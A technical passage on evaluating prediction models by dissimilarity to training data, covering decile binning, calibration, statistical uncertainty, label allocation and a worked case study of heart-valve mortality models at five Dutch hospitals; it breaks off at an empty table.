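Dividing test data into deciles always produces a "most dissimilar" tenth, even if that tenth is close to the training data. The tester can instead take the bin edges from held-out training data and use them at every site. For example, if 10% of held-out training patients have a dissimilarity score above 0.60, the top bin starts at 0.60 for the 2,000 patients scored at each of three hospitals.

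| Hospital | Score at which its own tenth decile starts | Patients scoring above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 20 |
| B | 0.60 | 200 |
| C | 0.95 | 800 |

Comparing the tenth deciles of hospitals A and C would compare fairly ordinary patients with very unusual ones. With the fixed edge, "above 0.60" means the same thing at all three hospitals, but the groups have very different sizes. Hospital A has only 20 patients in the top group, too few to measure the error there. The tester can merge that group with the one below it, but should then say that hospital A provides almost no evidence about dissimilar patients.

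Epidemiologists have run into the same problem. *Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) compares two studies of whether patients do better after colon cancer surgery at hospitals that perform more operations. Only one found an association. Each study divided hospitals into quartiles of its own data. The lowest quartile meant at most 57 operations in six years in one study and fewer than 61 in three years in the other, so the cut points differed about twofold in operations per year.

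Edges set from training data should come from scores on held-out cases, like the cutoffs described earlier. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Meyer and Pebesma tested six possible edges for the dissimilarity index on 972 simulated mapping tasks, each with 25 to 100 training points. The 95th percentile of the held-out scores worked best. The true error at locations within that edge differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, but it was considerably higher at locations beyond the edge.

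Bins with fixed edges are better for comparing sites or forecasting the error at a new one. Deciles of the test data are enough to show the shape of the curve at a single site, and they guarantee a usable number of cases in each group. A tester can compute both from the same scores.

### The number of groups

Using ten groups is a convention. Schultz and colleagues found that ten worked well for their data, but warn that the number of groups affects the measured errors and that ten may not be the best number. Bennette and Vickers describe a study of deaths after heart bypass surgery in which a smooth curve showed higher risk for patients with very low and very high body mass index. When the researchers divided the data into groups instead, the findings depended on whether they used three, four or five.

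With too few groups, high and low errors can cancel out within a group. With too many, each group contains too few cases. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off when testing whether predicted probabilities are correct. For n cases, N groups and a small deviation of size ε, the signal-to-noise ratio is about

nε² / √(2N)

If the deviation stays the same size, going from 10 groups to 40 halves the ratio, so the tester needs twice as many cases to restore it. More groups are therefore worthwhile only if they reveal a deviation that the wider groups averaged out.

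### Metrics that add up

Like the Brier score, any metric that averages a loss over cases can be split by decile. If group j contains n_j of the n cases and has average loss L_j, then

L = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n = (n₁/n) L₁ + … + (n₁₀/n) L₁₀

because the right-hand side only adds up the same losses in a different order. This covers squared error, the share of wrong predictions, and log loss, which is −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome.

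Log loss can depend heavily on a single case. If a predictor predicts a 0.1% risk of death for a patient who then dies, the loss is 6.9, which adds 0.035 to the average of a decile with 200 cases. For comparison, a predictor that correctly predicts a 4% risk for everyone has an average log loss of 0.17.

The root mean square error over all cases is the square root of the average of the squared decile errors. If nine deciles have an error of 0.2 and the tenth has 1.0, the error over all cases is √[(9 × 0.04 + 1)/10] = 0.37, while the average of the ten values is only 0.28. Averaging the decile values of R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a predictor explains, can also be misleading because each decile has its own variation. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* therefore recommends pooling all the predictions before computing R², instead of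 averaging the values from separate folds.

AUC compares pairs of cases, each made up of an event and a non-event, and most pairs span two deciles. With 80 events spread evenly over 2,000 cases, only a tenth of the pairs come from the same decile. Suppose the first decile contains one event with a predicted risk of 0.2 and one non-event with 0.1, and the tenth contains an event with 0.8 and a non-event with 0.5. The AUC is 1 in each decile but 0.75 for the two combined, because the event at 0.2 ranks below the non-event at 0.5.

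AUC is also unstable when there are few events. It is the share of non-events with a lower predicted risk than an event, averaged over all events. With eight events, moving one from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.125. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 based on 8 events and 192 non-events has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.95. Azizmalayeri and colleagues charted the Brier score by decile but reported AUC only for two larger groups, similar and dissimilar patients.

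### Calibration within a decile

A predictor is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. The tester can check this roughly in each decile by adding up the predicted probabilities and comparing the total with the number of events. If 200 patients in a decile have an average predicted risk of death of 4%, the expected number of deaths is 8. If 13 die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.6. Unlike the Brier score, this ratio shows whether the predictions are too high or too low.

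Comparing predicted and observed totals in each decile misses errors that cancel out. If the predicted risk is three points too high for half of a decile and three points too low for the other half, the totals match. Plotting observed against predicted risk within each decile would reveal these errors, but needs far more data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that, even with the better binned measures, a tester needs at least 500 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 10% and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. A test set would need 5,000 cases to have 500 in each decile.

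Averaging the absolute gaps between observed and predicted risk can also understate or overstate calibration error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* proves that grouping can only lower the true calibration error, because deviations cancel within groups. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that estimates from grouped data can still be too high, because a finite sample adds random gaps that don't cancel when their absolute values are averaged. With 200 cases per decile and a true risk of 4%, a perfectly calibrated predictor still has an average gap of about 1.1 percentage points.

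When computing the Brier score, the tester should use each case's own prediction, not the average prediction in its group. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that replacing predictions with group averages generally changes the score. The difference can be large in similarity deciles because they may mix high and low predictions. Suppose half the patients in a decile have a risk of 10%, the other half have a risk of 90%, and the predictor gives each patient the correct risk. The expected Brier score is 0.09, but it would be 0.25 if every prediction were replaced with the average of 50%.

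### Eight events in a decile

Consider a test set of 2,000 cases in which 4% have the event. This is close to one of the Dutch hospitals that Azizmalayeri and colleagues studied, where 3.9% of 2,005 patients died within 30 days. Each decile contains 200 cases and about 8 events. For an observed rate r in n cases, the Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula when events are rare, is

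[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 8 events in 200 cases, it runs from about 2% to 8%. For a decile without any events, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, whereas this one runs from 0 to 1.9%.

Suppose each decile has 200 people and the true risk is 4% in every decile, so each has 8 expected events. By chance, a given decile will have 13 or more events about 6% of the time, and the probability that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. If the predictor correctly gives everyone a risk of 4%, having 13 events instead of 8 raises a decile's Brier score from 0.038 to 0.061. The curve would then show a 60% increase in error even though the predictor is as good there as anywhere else.

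The false alarm rate is 6% if the tester decides beforehand to look at the tenth decile, but 46% if the tester picks whichever decile looks worst. To keep the chance of a false alarm in any of the ten deciles below 5%, the tester would have to require 17 events in a decile, more than twice the expected number. Bennette and Vickers cite a study that compared the rate of Alzheimer's disease in the shortest quarter of men with the rates in the three taller quarters. One of the three comparisons was statistically significant, and the study's abstract reported it without mentioning the other two.

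The intervals need the same correction. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) distinguishes between an interval for one point on a curve and a band that covers the whole curve at once. For ten deciles, a simple way to get such a band is to use 99.5% intervals (z = 2.81). The interval for 8 events in 200 cases then runs from about 1.5% to 10%. *On Binscatter* (2019) notes that people often judge by eye whether a binned plot rises steadily, and argues that testing this requires a band.

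More cases help slowly. Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many, or 8,000 in this example.

### Failure in the farthest 1%

A decile can also be too wide. Suppose the error is 0.05 for all but the most dissimilar 1% of cases, where it is 0.30. These cases make up a tenth of the last decile, so its error is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075

Average error rises by only half in the last decile, even though error on the cases that fail is six times the normal level. The rise could also be mistaken for chance. With events as rare as those in the example above, the standard error of a decile's Brier score is about 0.013, so an increase of 0.025 is only about two standard errors.

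Bennette and Vickers found this kind of dilution in real data on prostate cancer and PSA, a protein measured in the blood. The quarter of men with the highest PSA had an average cancer risk of 30%, but the risk was 22% for men between the 75th and 85th percentiles and 54% for the top 5%. PSA in the top quarter ranged from about 5 to 100 ng/ml, a much wider range than in the other three quarters combined. The last decile of a dissimilarity score often covers a similarly wide range, because there is no limit to how far an input can be from the training data.

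The tester can split the last decile at the 95th and 99th percentiles. But with 2,000 cases, the last 1% contains only 20 cases and fewer than one expected event, so the tester needs more labelled cases in the tail to detect a failure there.

### Fixed-width groups and smoothed curves

Groups that cover equal ranges of the score mean the same thing at every site, but their sizes can be very unequal. In an extreme case, using the kernel density score with ten features and training data that follow a standard normal distribution, about 92% of familiar cases score between 0.9 and 1. With ten equal-width groups, the other nine would contain only 8% of the familiar cases. In studies of calibration error, which group cases by predicted probability, equal-size groups generally gave less biased estimates than equal-width groups.

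A smoothed curve avoids edges altogether. The error at a score s is a weighted average over cases with nearby scores:

L(s) = [K((s₁ − s)/h)ℓ₁ + … + K((sₙ − s)/h)ℓₙ] / [K((s₁ − s)/h) + … + K((sₙ − s)/h)]

K is a kernel with bandwidth h, as in a kernel density estimate. Choosing h involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of groups. The curve is least reliable at its most dissimilar end, where there are few cases and they all lie on one side of the point being estimated.

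Bennette and Vickers recommend splines, which join several polynomial curves smoothly. In the PSA data, estimates from quartiles were wrong by more than five percentage points for nearly a third of the men. Spline estimates were that far off for about one in 15. But a flexible curve can bend where the true relation doesn't, so the tester should plot it with its confidence band.

The CAST software computes the error in a moving window along the dissimilarity index and fits a smooth curve with a restricted shape to the results. It can repeat cross-validation with folds ranging from three large clusters to single points, which provides errors over a wide range of dissimilarity. The software then uses the curve to calculate an expected error for every location on the map. Its example maps the number of plant species in South America and adds a second map of the expected errors.

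*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) averages the differences between outcomes and predictions among inputs that are close in a learned representation with more than one dimension. This can separate two groups of patients who are equally far from the training data when the model overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for the other. Dividing patients by similarity alone would put both groups in the same decile, where their errors would cancel out.

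### Monotone fits

If error can only rise with dissimilarity, the tester can build that into the fit. Isotonic regression finds the curve that never falls and has the smallest squared distance from the data. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it by going through the values in order and averaging neighbours whenever a later value is lower than an earlier one. For five groups of equal size with errors of

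0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.09

it averages the three middle values and returns

0.04, 0.053, 0.053, 0.053, 0.09

The method works the same way on single cases, so nobody has to choose group edges. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses it to plot observed against predicted risk and shows that the fitted curve converges to the true one as the sample grows, if the true curve never falls. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) criticises ordinary binning as unstable and ad hoc, and notes that each flat stretch of the fit can be read as a group whose edges are determined by the data.

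The assumption is reasonable for predicted risks, since a higher prediction should mean a higher risk. It is less safe for similarity scores, which can rank foreign inputs as familiar. In the earlier example, likelihoods put all the foreign images in the first decile, where the error was 0.25, compared with 0.05 in each of the other nine. An isotonic fit would average all ten and return a flat line at 0.07, hiding the failure. The tester should plot the unconstrained deciles before fitting a monotone curve.

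### Cumulative curves and worst-case groups

To draw a cumulative curve, the tester sorts the cases from most to least similar and plots the running total of their losses, divided by the total number of cases. The slope between any two points is the average error of the cases between them. In the example where the farthest 1% fails, the curve climbs with a slope of 0.05 until it reaches 0.0495, then bends upward to a slope of 0.30 and ends at 0.0525. The bend shows where the failure begins, even though that point falls inside the last decile.

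*Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) uses this kind of plot to compare groups of people, and argues that binning can smooth away important information. Subtracting the overall average from each loss makes the plot easier to read, because it stays near zero if the error doesn't depend on similarity. Two standard statistics, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper, summarise how far the plot strays from zero. But slopes are harder to judge by eye than heights, and a slope based on 20 cases is as uncertain as the average of those cases.

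Another approach, used by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, is to find the worst-performing fraction of the data directly and estimate the average loss in it. The tester chooses the size of the fraction and the variables that may define the group. A second model then estimates the expected loss from those variables, and the method selects the cases where it is highest. The second model is fitted on other cases, so that a case isn't selected just because its own loss happened to be high.

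If similarity is the only variable and the fraction is 10%, this method would find the tenth of the test data with the highest error, even if those cases were moderately or very similar to the training data. Like an error curve, it can only measure error on the kinds of cases in the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example that data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a predictor would perform in intensive care.

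### Labels for a thin tail

Inputs are often plentiful while labels are expensive, for instance when a doctor has to review each record. Similarity scores don't need labels, so the tester can score every input before choosing which to label. Suppose the tester has 20,000 scored inputs and money for 1,000 labels. Suppose also that the predictor is wrong on 30% of the inputs in the 1% farthest from the training data, and on 5% of the rest.

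| Group | Inputs | Labels in proportion to size | Labels by Neyman allocation | Labels with extra in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciles 1–9 | 18,000 | 900 | 890 | 600 |
| Rest of decile 10 | 1,800 | 90 | 89 | 200 |
| Farthest 1% | 200 | 10 | 21 | 200 |
| Margin of error for the farthest 1% | – | ±28 points | ±20 points | ±6 points |

Neyman allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, which makes the estimate of the overall error as precise as possible. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider this allocation generally infeasible because the tester doesn't know those standard deviations before labelling. They allocate labels in proportion to size instead. Neither method suits an error curve, because the overall error depends so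 little on the farthest 1% that even Neyman allocation gives that group only 21 labels.

Putting a fifth of the labels in the tail costs little in this example. The margin of error for the overall error rate grows from 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. But the tester has to weight each group by its share of the inputs:

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0525

A plain average over the 1,000 labelled cases would give 0.10, nearly twice the true error.

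The tester can also choose which cases to label within a group. In importance sampling, the tester more often picks cases the predictor is more likely to get wrong, such as those where it is least certain, and gives each one less weight in the average to compensate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine this with sampling by group. They measure the benefit as the ratio of the mean squared error under plain random sampling to that under the combined method.

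| Dataset | Labels | Groups only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 50 | – | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (small set) | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |

On MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, the combination reached 8.97 with 100 labels. Combining the methods usually helped, but importance sampling alone did better on the small set of digits. These figures are for the overall error rate, not the error in each group.

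Importance sampling is riskier in the tail, where a predictor may be confidently wrong. If the tester samples by uncertainty, those cases are rarely selected, and the few that are carry very large weights. Every case needs some chance of selection, but when weights are this unequal, a group's number of labels can overstate how much information it provides. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) handles unequal weights in survey data by choosing groups with a similar ratio of the sum of the squared weights to the square of their sum. The inverse of that ratio is an effective number of cases. It is 200 for 200 cases with equal weights, but only 200²/10,100, or about 4, for 100 cases with a weight of 1 and one case with a weight of 100.

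## What a rise in the most dissimilar decile means

A sharp rise in error in the tenth decile may mean that the predictor fails on cases unlike its training data. The error could also rise because those cases are harder to predict, because inputs and outcomes are related differently at the test site, because the records contain mistakes, or by chance. The Dutch heart-valve study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues is a useful test case because one of its error curves has this shape.

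### Five hospitals, five error curves

Azizmalayeri and colleagues predicted death within 30 days of transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI), in which doctors replace a narrowed heart valve through a catheter. TAVI is meant for patients who can't have open surgery or would face a very high risk from it. The Netherlands Heart Registration supplied records of 23,418 patients treated at 16 centres between 2013 and 2023. The study used data from the five largest hospitals, covering 10,693 patients, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days.

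They held out one hospital at a time. They fitted a logistic regression with 15 variables, such as age, kidney function and earlier heart surgery, to a random 80% of the patients at the other four hospitals, and used the remaining 20% for internal validation. Then they tested the model on the held-out hospital's patients and used an autoencoder to score those patients for similarity to the training data. This gave five models and five error curves.

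| Hospital held out | Patients | Died within 30 days | Rise in error with dissimilarity | Gap between internal and external error | Patients beyond the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | Pronounced | Shrank or vanished after matching | Many |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | Milder | None reported | Few |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | Pronounced | Shrank or vanished after matching | Few |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | Pronounced, sharp in the last decile | Shrank or vanished after matching | Many |
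| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | Milder | Remained after matching | Many |

The Brier score rose with dissimilarity at every hospital. At Hospital 4 it rose gradually at first and then jumped in the tenth decile.

For the matched comparison, Azizmalayeri and colleagues weighted the external patients to resemble the training patients. This removed most or all of the gap between internal and external error at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so they attribute the gap there mainly to case mix. This result is less certain than the curves because weights based on reconstruction errors can be wrong, as explained earlier.

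They also split each hospital's patients at the 90th percentile of the training data's scores. Brier scores were markedly higher for patients beyond this cutoff at all five hospitals.

### The case for a filter

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model performs reasonably up to the last decile and much worse from there, whereas a standard external test at Hospital 4 would suggest that it doesn't transfer. They think the four hospitals that supplied the training data can use the model if a filter flags highly dissimilar patients and withholds their predictions. For Hospital 4, where such patients are a substantial part of the population, they recommend adapting the model to them. Hospitals 2 and 3 have few such patients, so a filter would be enough.

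This advice makes sense if the model's predictions are wrong for dissimilar patients. If those patients die more often and the model predicts this correctly, the filter would withhold sound predictions from the people at highest risk. If their records contain errors, the hospital should correct the records. If the rise is due to chance, no change is needed.

### More deaths, higher Brier scores

The Brier score depends on how risky the patients are as well as on how good the predictions are. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the expected score for a patient with predicted risk p and true risk q as

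p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) remains even if the prediction is exactly right. Only (p − q)² comes from a wrong prediction, and it is often small. If a patient's true risk is 10% and the model predicts 20%, the mistake adds 0.01 to the expected score. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts both correctly, the expected score rises by 0.07.

Suppose a predictor gives every patient the average risk of their group. At Hospital 4's death rate of 3.9%, its Brier score would be 0.039 × 0.961 = 0.037. In a group where 8% die, it would be 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074. The score is about twice as high in the second group, but the predictor is no less skilled there, since it can't tell one patient from another in either group.

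Prediction errors alone would have to be very large to have the same effect. If the death rate stayed at 3.9%, the predicted risks would have to differ from the true ones by about 19 percentage points (root mean square) to add another 0.037.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report Brier scores and AUCs by decile, but not mortality, so a reader can't tell how much of the jump at Hospital 4 came from additional deaths. Some of it plausibly did, because an autoencoder tends to give high dissimilarity scores to patients with extreme kidney values or rare, serious conditions, and these patients are probably more likely to die.

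They do report that the AUC also differed between the patients on either side of the cutoff. A higher death rate doesn't by itself lower the AUC, so the difference is some evidence that the model ranked dissimilar patients less well. But these two groups aren't the deciles, and the AUC can also be lower in a group because its patients' true risks are closer together.

Patients can also be harder to predict without dying more often. Suppose that in one decile a tenth of the patients have a 30% risk and the rest have a 1% risk. The average risk is 3.9%, and correct predictions have an expected score of 0.030. If every patient in another decile has a 3.9% risk, correct predictions have an expected score of 0.037, about a quarter higher. The increase can't be larger in this example, because 0.037 is the highest expected score that correct predictions can have at this death rate. Less predictable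 patients could therefore explain a gradual rise in the score, but probably not a doubling.

### Skill relative to the base rate

One remedy is to compare the Brier score in each decile with the score from giving everyone that decile's observed event rate, ȳ:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

A scaled Brier score of 1 means the predictor got every outcome exactly right, 0 means it did no better than predicting the base rate, and a negative score means it did worse. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for the early identification*, a study of long COVID, uses this scale because the ordinary Brier score depends on how common the outcome is.

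In *Machine learning versus conventional methods for prehospital detection of stroke*, about 16% of the patients had one of the two kinds of stroke the models were meant to detect, so the reference score is 0.136. The two models had Brier scores of roughly 0.06 and 0.04, or scaled scores of 54% and 70%. In a population where 4% had such a stroke, a Brier score of 0.04 would be slightly worse than predicting 4% for every patient.

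Scaling also removes much of the effect of chance. In the earlier example, 13 deaths instead of the expected eight raised a correct predictor's Brier score by 60%. The reference score would rise almost as much, so the scaled score would fall only from 0 to about −1%.

A low scaled score doesn't necessarily mean the predictor is poor. Hoessly simulated patients from a model of osteoporosis, based on a survey in which 7% of people had the disease. Predictions equal to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.054, while predicting the base rate for everyone would score about 0.065. Even the true risks therefore had a scaled score of only 17%.

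In small samples, perfect predictions can score worse than the base rate, partly because the base rate is calculated from the same outcomes used for scoring. When Hoessly spread the true risks evenly between 0 and 20%, this happened in 6% of simulated samples of 300 patients. A slightly negative score in a decile of 200 is therefore weak evidence that the model has failed.

Two groups with the same event rate can also have different expected scores. In Hoessly, perfect predictions scored 0.200 when the true risks clustered around 50%. When the risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179. In both cases half the patients had the event, so scaling by the base rate would still make the worse predictions look better.

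### Benchmarks from the predictor's own risks

Another benchmark is the Brier score we would expect if the predicted risks were correct. The tester can compute it without patient outcomes by averaging p(1 − p) over the patients in a decile, where p is a patient's predicted risk. If the predictor assigns higher risks to dissimilar patients, this expected score rises too.

The table compares an ordinary decile with three possible tenth deciles. For simplicity, every patient in a decile has the same true risk and the same predicted risk.

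| Decile | Predicted risk | True risk | Expected Brier score | Base-rate score | Score if predictions were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, correct predictions | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Riskier patients, correct predictions | 8% | 8% | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Riskier patients, predictions too low | 3.9% | 8% | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Ordinary patients, predictions far too high | 23% | 3.9% | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.177 |

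The three tenth deciles would look almost the same on an error curve. The base rate reveals the predictions that are far too high, but it hardly separates correct predictions for riskier patients from predictions that are half what they should be. The last column and the ratio of observed to expected deaths described earlier both distinguish these two cases.

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from the effect of wrong regression coefficients. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe two of these benchmarks for the AUC:

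- **Model-based AUC:** the tester draws artificial outcomes for the external patients from their predicted risks, at least 100 times each, and computes the AUC on those outcomes. This is the AUC to expect if the predictions are right.
- **Refitted AUC:** the tester fits the same model again to the external patients and computes its AUC. This shows roughly the best that a model of this form can do with these patients.

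Both benchmarks were applied to a model that uses age, motor response and pupil reaction to predict death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 on the training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of those studies show how to read the benchmarks.

| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
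| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The AUC fell slightly in both SLIN and HIT II, but for different reasons. The SLIN patients were more alike, so even a correct model would have ranked them less well. The HIT II patients were more varied, and a correct model should have reached 0.77. Refitting gave 0.73, so part of the shortfall came from coefficients that didn't suit these patients. In APOE, the predictor ranked patients much better than its predicted risks implied, and refitting did not improve the ranking.

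A tester can use a refitted model in the same way for the tenth decile. If its error is as high as the original's, the patients are hard to predict from these variables. If its error is much lower, the original predictor is wrong for those patients. The tester has to compare both models on the same patients, because the difference between two predictors' Brier scores can change with case mix, as *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) points out.

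The tester should score the refitted model on patients left out of the refit, because scoring it on the same patients would make it look too good. At Hospital 4, the tenth decile had only about eight deaths, far too few to estimate 15 coefficients. The whole hospital had about 78, which is still few. A smaller change would be to keep the original coefficients and re-estimate only the overall level of risk and the spread of the predictions.

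### Failed extrapolation

A refitted model can show that the original predictor is wrong, but not why. The original predictor may have had too few training examples in that region. Logistic regression then extends the pattern it found elsewhere, and its predictions there can be far off.

Suppose the average patient has a 4% risk of death and the log-odds rise by 0.4 for each standard deviation of some blood value. For a patient six standard deviations above the mean, the model predicts a 31% risk. If the true risk levels off at 10%, the expected Brier score is about 0.14, whereas a prediction of 10% would score 0.09.

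Failed extrapolation should leave several traces:

- Predictions in the tenth decile are too high or too low in a consistent way, and the error grows with distance along particular variables.
- Models of different kinds that agree on ordinary patients give very different risks to these patients.
- The error falls when the developer adds similar patients to the training data, even if they come from other hospitals.

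The Dutch registry could provide such a test. Its 11 other centres treated 12,725 patients whom the study didn't use. Researchers could add those who resemble the patients in Hospital 4's tenth decile to the training data and refit the model. If the error at Hospital 4 fell, a shortage of examples would be a good explanation. If it fell only after they added patients from Hospital 4, something specific to that hospital would be a more likely explanation.

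### Concept shift

The tester can look for concept shift by comparing patients with the same similarity scores at the old and new sites. The four hospitals used to develop Hospital 4's predictor had 8,688 patients. About 870 of them lie beyond the 90th percentile cutoff, like the patients the filter would flag. Cross-validation would give each of these 870 patients a prediction from a model that was not trained on their outcome.

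If the predictor does just as badly on those 870 patients, the rise at Hospital 4 probably isn't due to concept shift. Either the predictor has not learned this region well, or the patients in it are riskier or harder to predict. If it does well on them and badly on Hospital 4's patients, the relation between inputs and outcomes may differ at Hospital 4. The tester would still need to check that the two groups contain the same sort of patients, because patients with equal similarity scores can still differ.

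Concept shift can also affect patients who are similar to the training data, so it more typically raises error above the internal validation level in all ten deciles than in the last one alone. A filter based on similarity would do little to reduce that error.

### The gap at Hospital 5

Azizmalayeri and colleagues identify Hospital 5 as a possible case of concept shift. Its gap remained after matching, which they interpret as a sign that the model may be less reliable than the internal test suggested. At Hospital 5, 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals, and matching raised Hospital 5's rate only to 2.8%. Patients with similar inputs may therefore have had a lower risk of death at Hospital 5 than at the other hospitals.

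This might be true, but it doesn't readily explain a worse Brier score. When predicted risks are below 50%, fewer deaths lower the expected score. If the model gave everyone a 3.4% risk, it would score 0.033 at the other hospitals and 0.026 at Hospital 5. To score 0.033 or worse at Hospital 5, the model would have to miss the true risks by at least 8 percentage points (root mean square), so overestimating everyone's risk by less than one point could not explain a score that bad.

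The difference in mortality is also uncertain. Hospital 5 had about 45 deaths, and the 0.7-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance could also explain a difference in Brier score of up to roughly 0.01, about a third of the score itself, between Hospital 5 and the internal test sample.

Doctors at Hospital 5 reached the heart through the artery in the groin in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. This difference may explain the model's error at that hospital. If the other hospitals use different routes mainly when a patient's arteries are in poor condition, the model may have learned to associate those routes with a higher risk. That association may be much weaker at Hospital 5, where those routes are common. A tester could check this by comparing predicted and observed deaths separately for each route. If the model overestimates the risk only for patients treated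 through other routes, developers should correct the coefficient for the route.

### Faulty and missing data

Data errors can make an ordinary patient look dissimilar and give the predictor the wrong inputs. Suppose one hospital records creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while the training data use micromoles per litre. A value that should be 106 appears as 1.2. The patient's other kidney measurement is unchanged, so an autoencoder scores the combination as very unusual. The predictor also receives a creatinine value close to zero and may predict the wrong risk.

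*Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes a real case in which a model was trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. The researchers' tests pointed to the number of emergency-department visits as an explanation for the effects of both covariate shift and concept shift. The two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After the researchers corrected it, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

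Having many missing values can instead make a patient look more typical than they are. In the heart-valve study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues filled in missing values with a method fitted only to the training patients, who came from other hospitals, so the filled-in values follow the patterns at those hospitals. If the model predicts poorly for patients with many missing values, the error will appear among the similar deciles.

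The tester can count missing values in each decile, compare the range of every variable between hospitals, and have someone check the tenth decile's records against the original files. A large difference at one hospital is worth investigating even if it is real. For example, the average pressure in the artery to the lungs was 35 mmHg at Hospital 3 and 29 or 30 at the other four. Hospital 3's patients may have been sicker, or its staff may have measured or recorded the pressure differently.

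### Chance

As calculated earlier, a decile with eight expected deaths has a 6% chance of 13 or more. If the tenth decile at each of the five hospitals had eight expected deaths, the chance of 13 or more in at least one of them would be about 27%. A sharp rise at one of the five hospitals is therefore not very surprising, even if dissimilarity has no effect on the error.

*External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients* found that the Brier score and AUC varied widely across small random subsamples of 41,239 Dutch intensive-care admissions. Comparing scores directly, without statistical analysis, was unreliable.

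The general upward trend in the heart-valve study is more convincing, because it appeared at all five hospitals and each curve used different patients. The best way to test the jump would be to combine the hospitals' tenth deciles, which contain about 1,070 patients in total. At the average death rate of 3.3%, about 35 of them would die, and the 95% interval would run from 2.4% to 4.5%, so a true rate of 8% would stand out clearly. However, combining the hospitals would hide a problem that existed only at Hospital 4.

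### Three parts of a performance loss

The three-part split of a performance loss in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, has an exact formula. In it, P is the training distribution, Q is the new one, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the predictor's expected errors at input x under the old and new relations. S is a distribution over inputs that are common in both settings. The loss of performance is

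E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The terms on the right are, in order, the shift to the shared inputs, the change in the relation on those inputs, and the shift from the shared inputs to the new ones. Unlike the two-term formula given earlier, this one doesn't need the old relation at inputs that never occurred in the old setting.

Cai and colleagues give an input x the shared density

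s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

where p and q are the densities of inputs under P and Q. It is high only where both densities are high. To estimate it, the tester trains a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, every training case gets a weight proportional to its probability of being new, and every new case gets a weight proportional to its probability of coming from the training data. Cases that the classifier can easily identify therefore count for very little.

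Suppose the patients fall into three groups.

| Group | Share in training | Share in the new hospital | Shared distribution | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 67% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Frail | 20% | 40% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Extreme | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The average error rises from 0.038 to 0.088. Of this 0.050 increase, 0.005 is due to the greater share of frail patients in the shared distribution, 0.007 to the changed relation, and 0.038 to the move from the shared distribution to the new hospital. Most of that last amount comes from the extreme patients, a group absent from the training data.

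The study used census data to show how each result can point to a different remedy. The task was to predict whether a person had a job.

| Training data | Main cause of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
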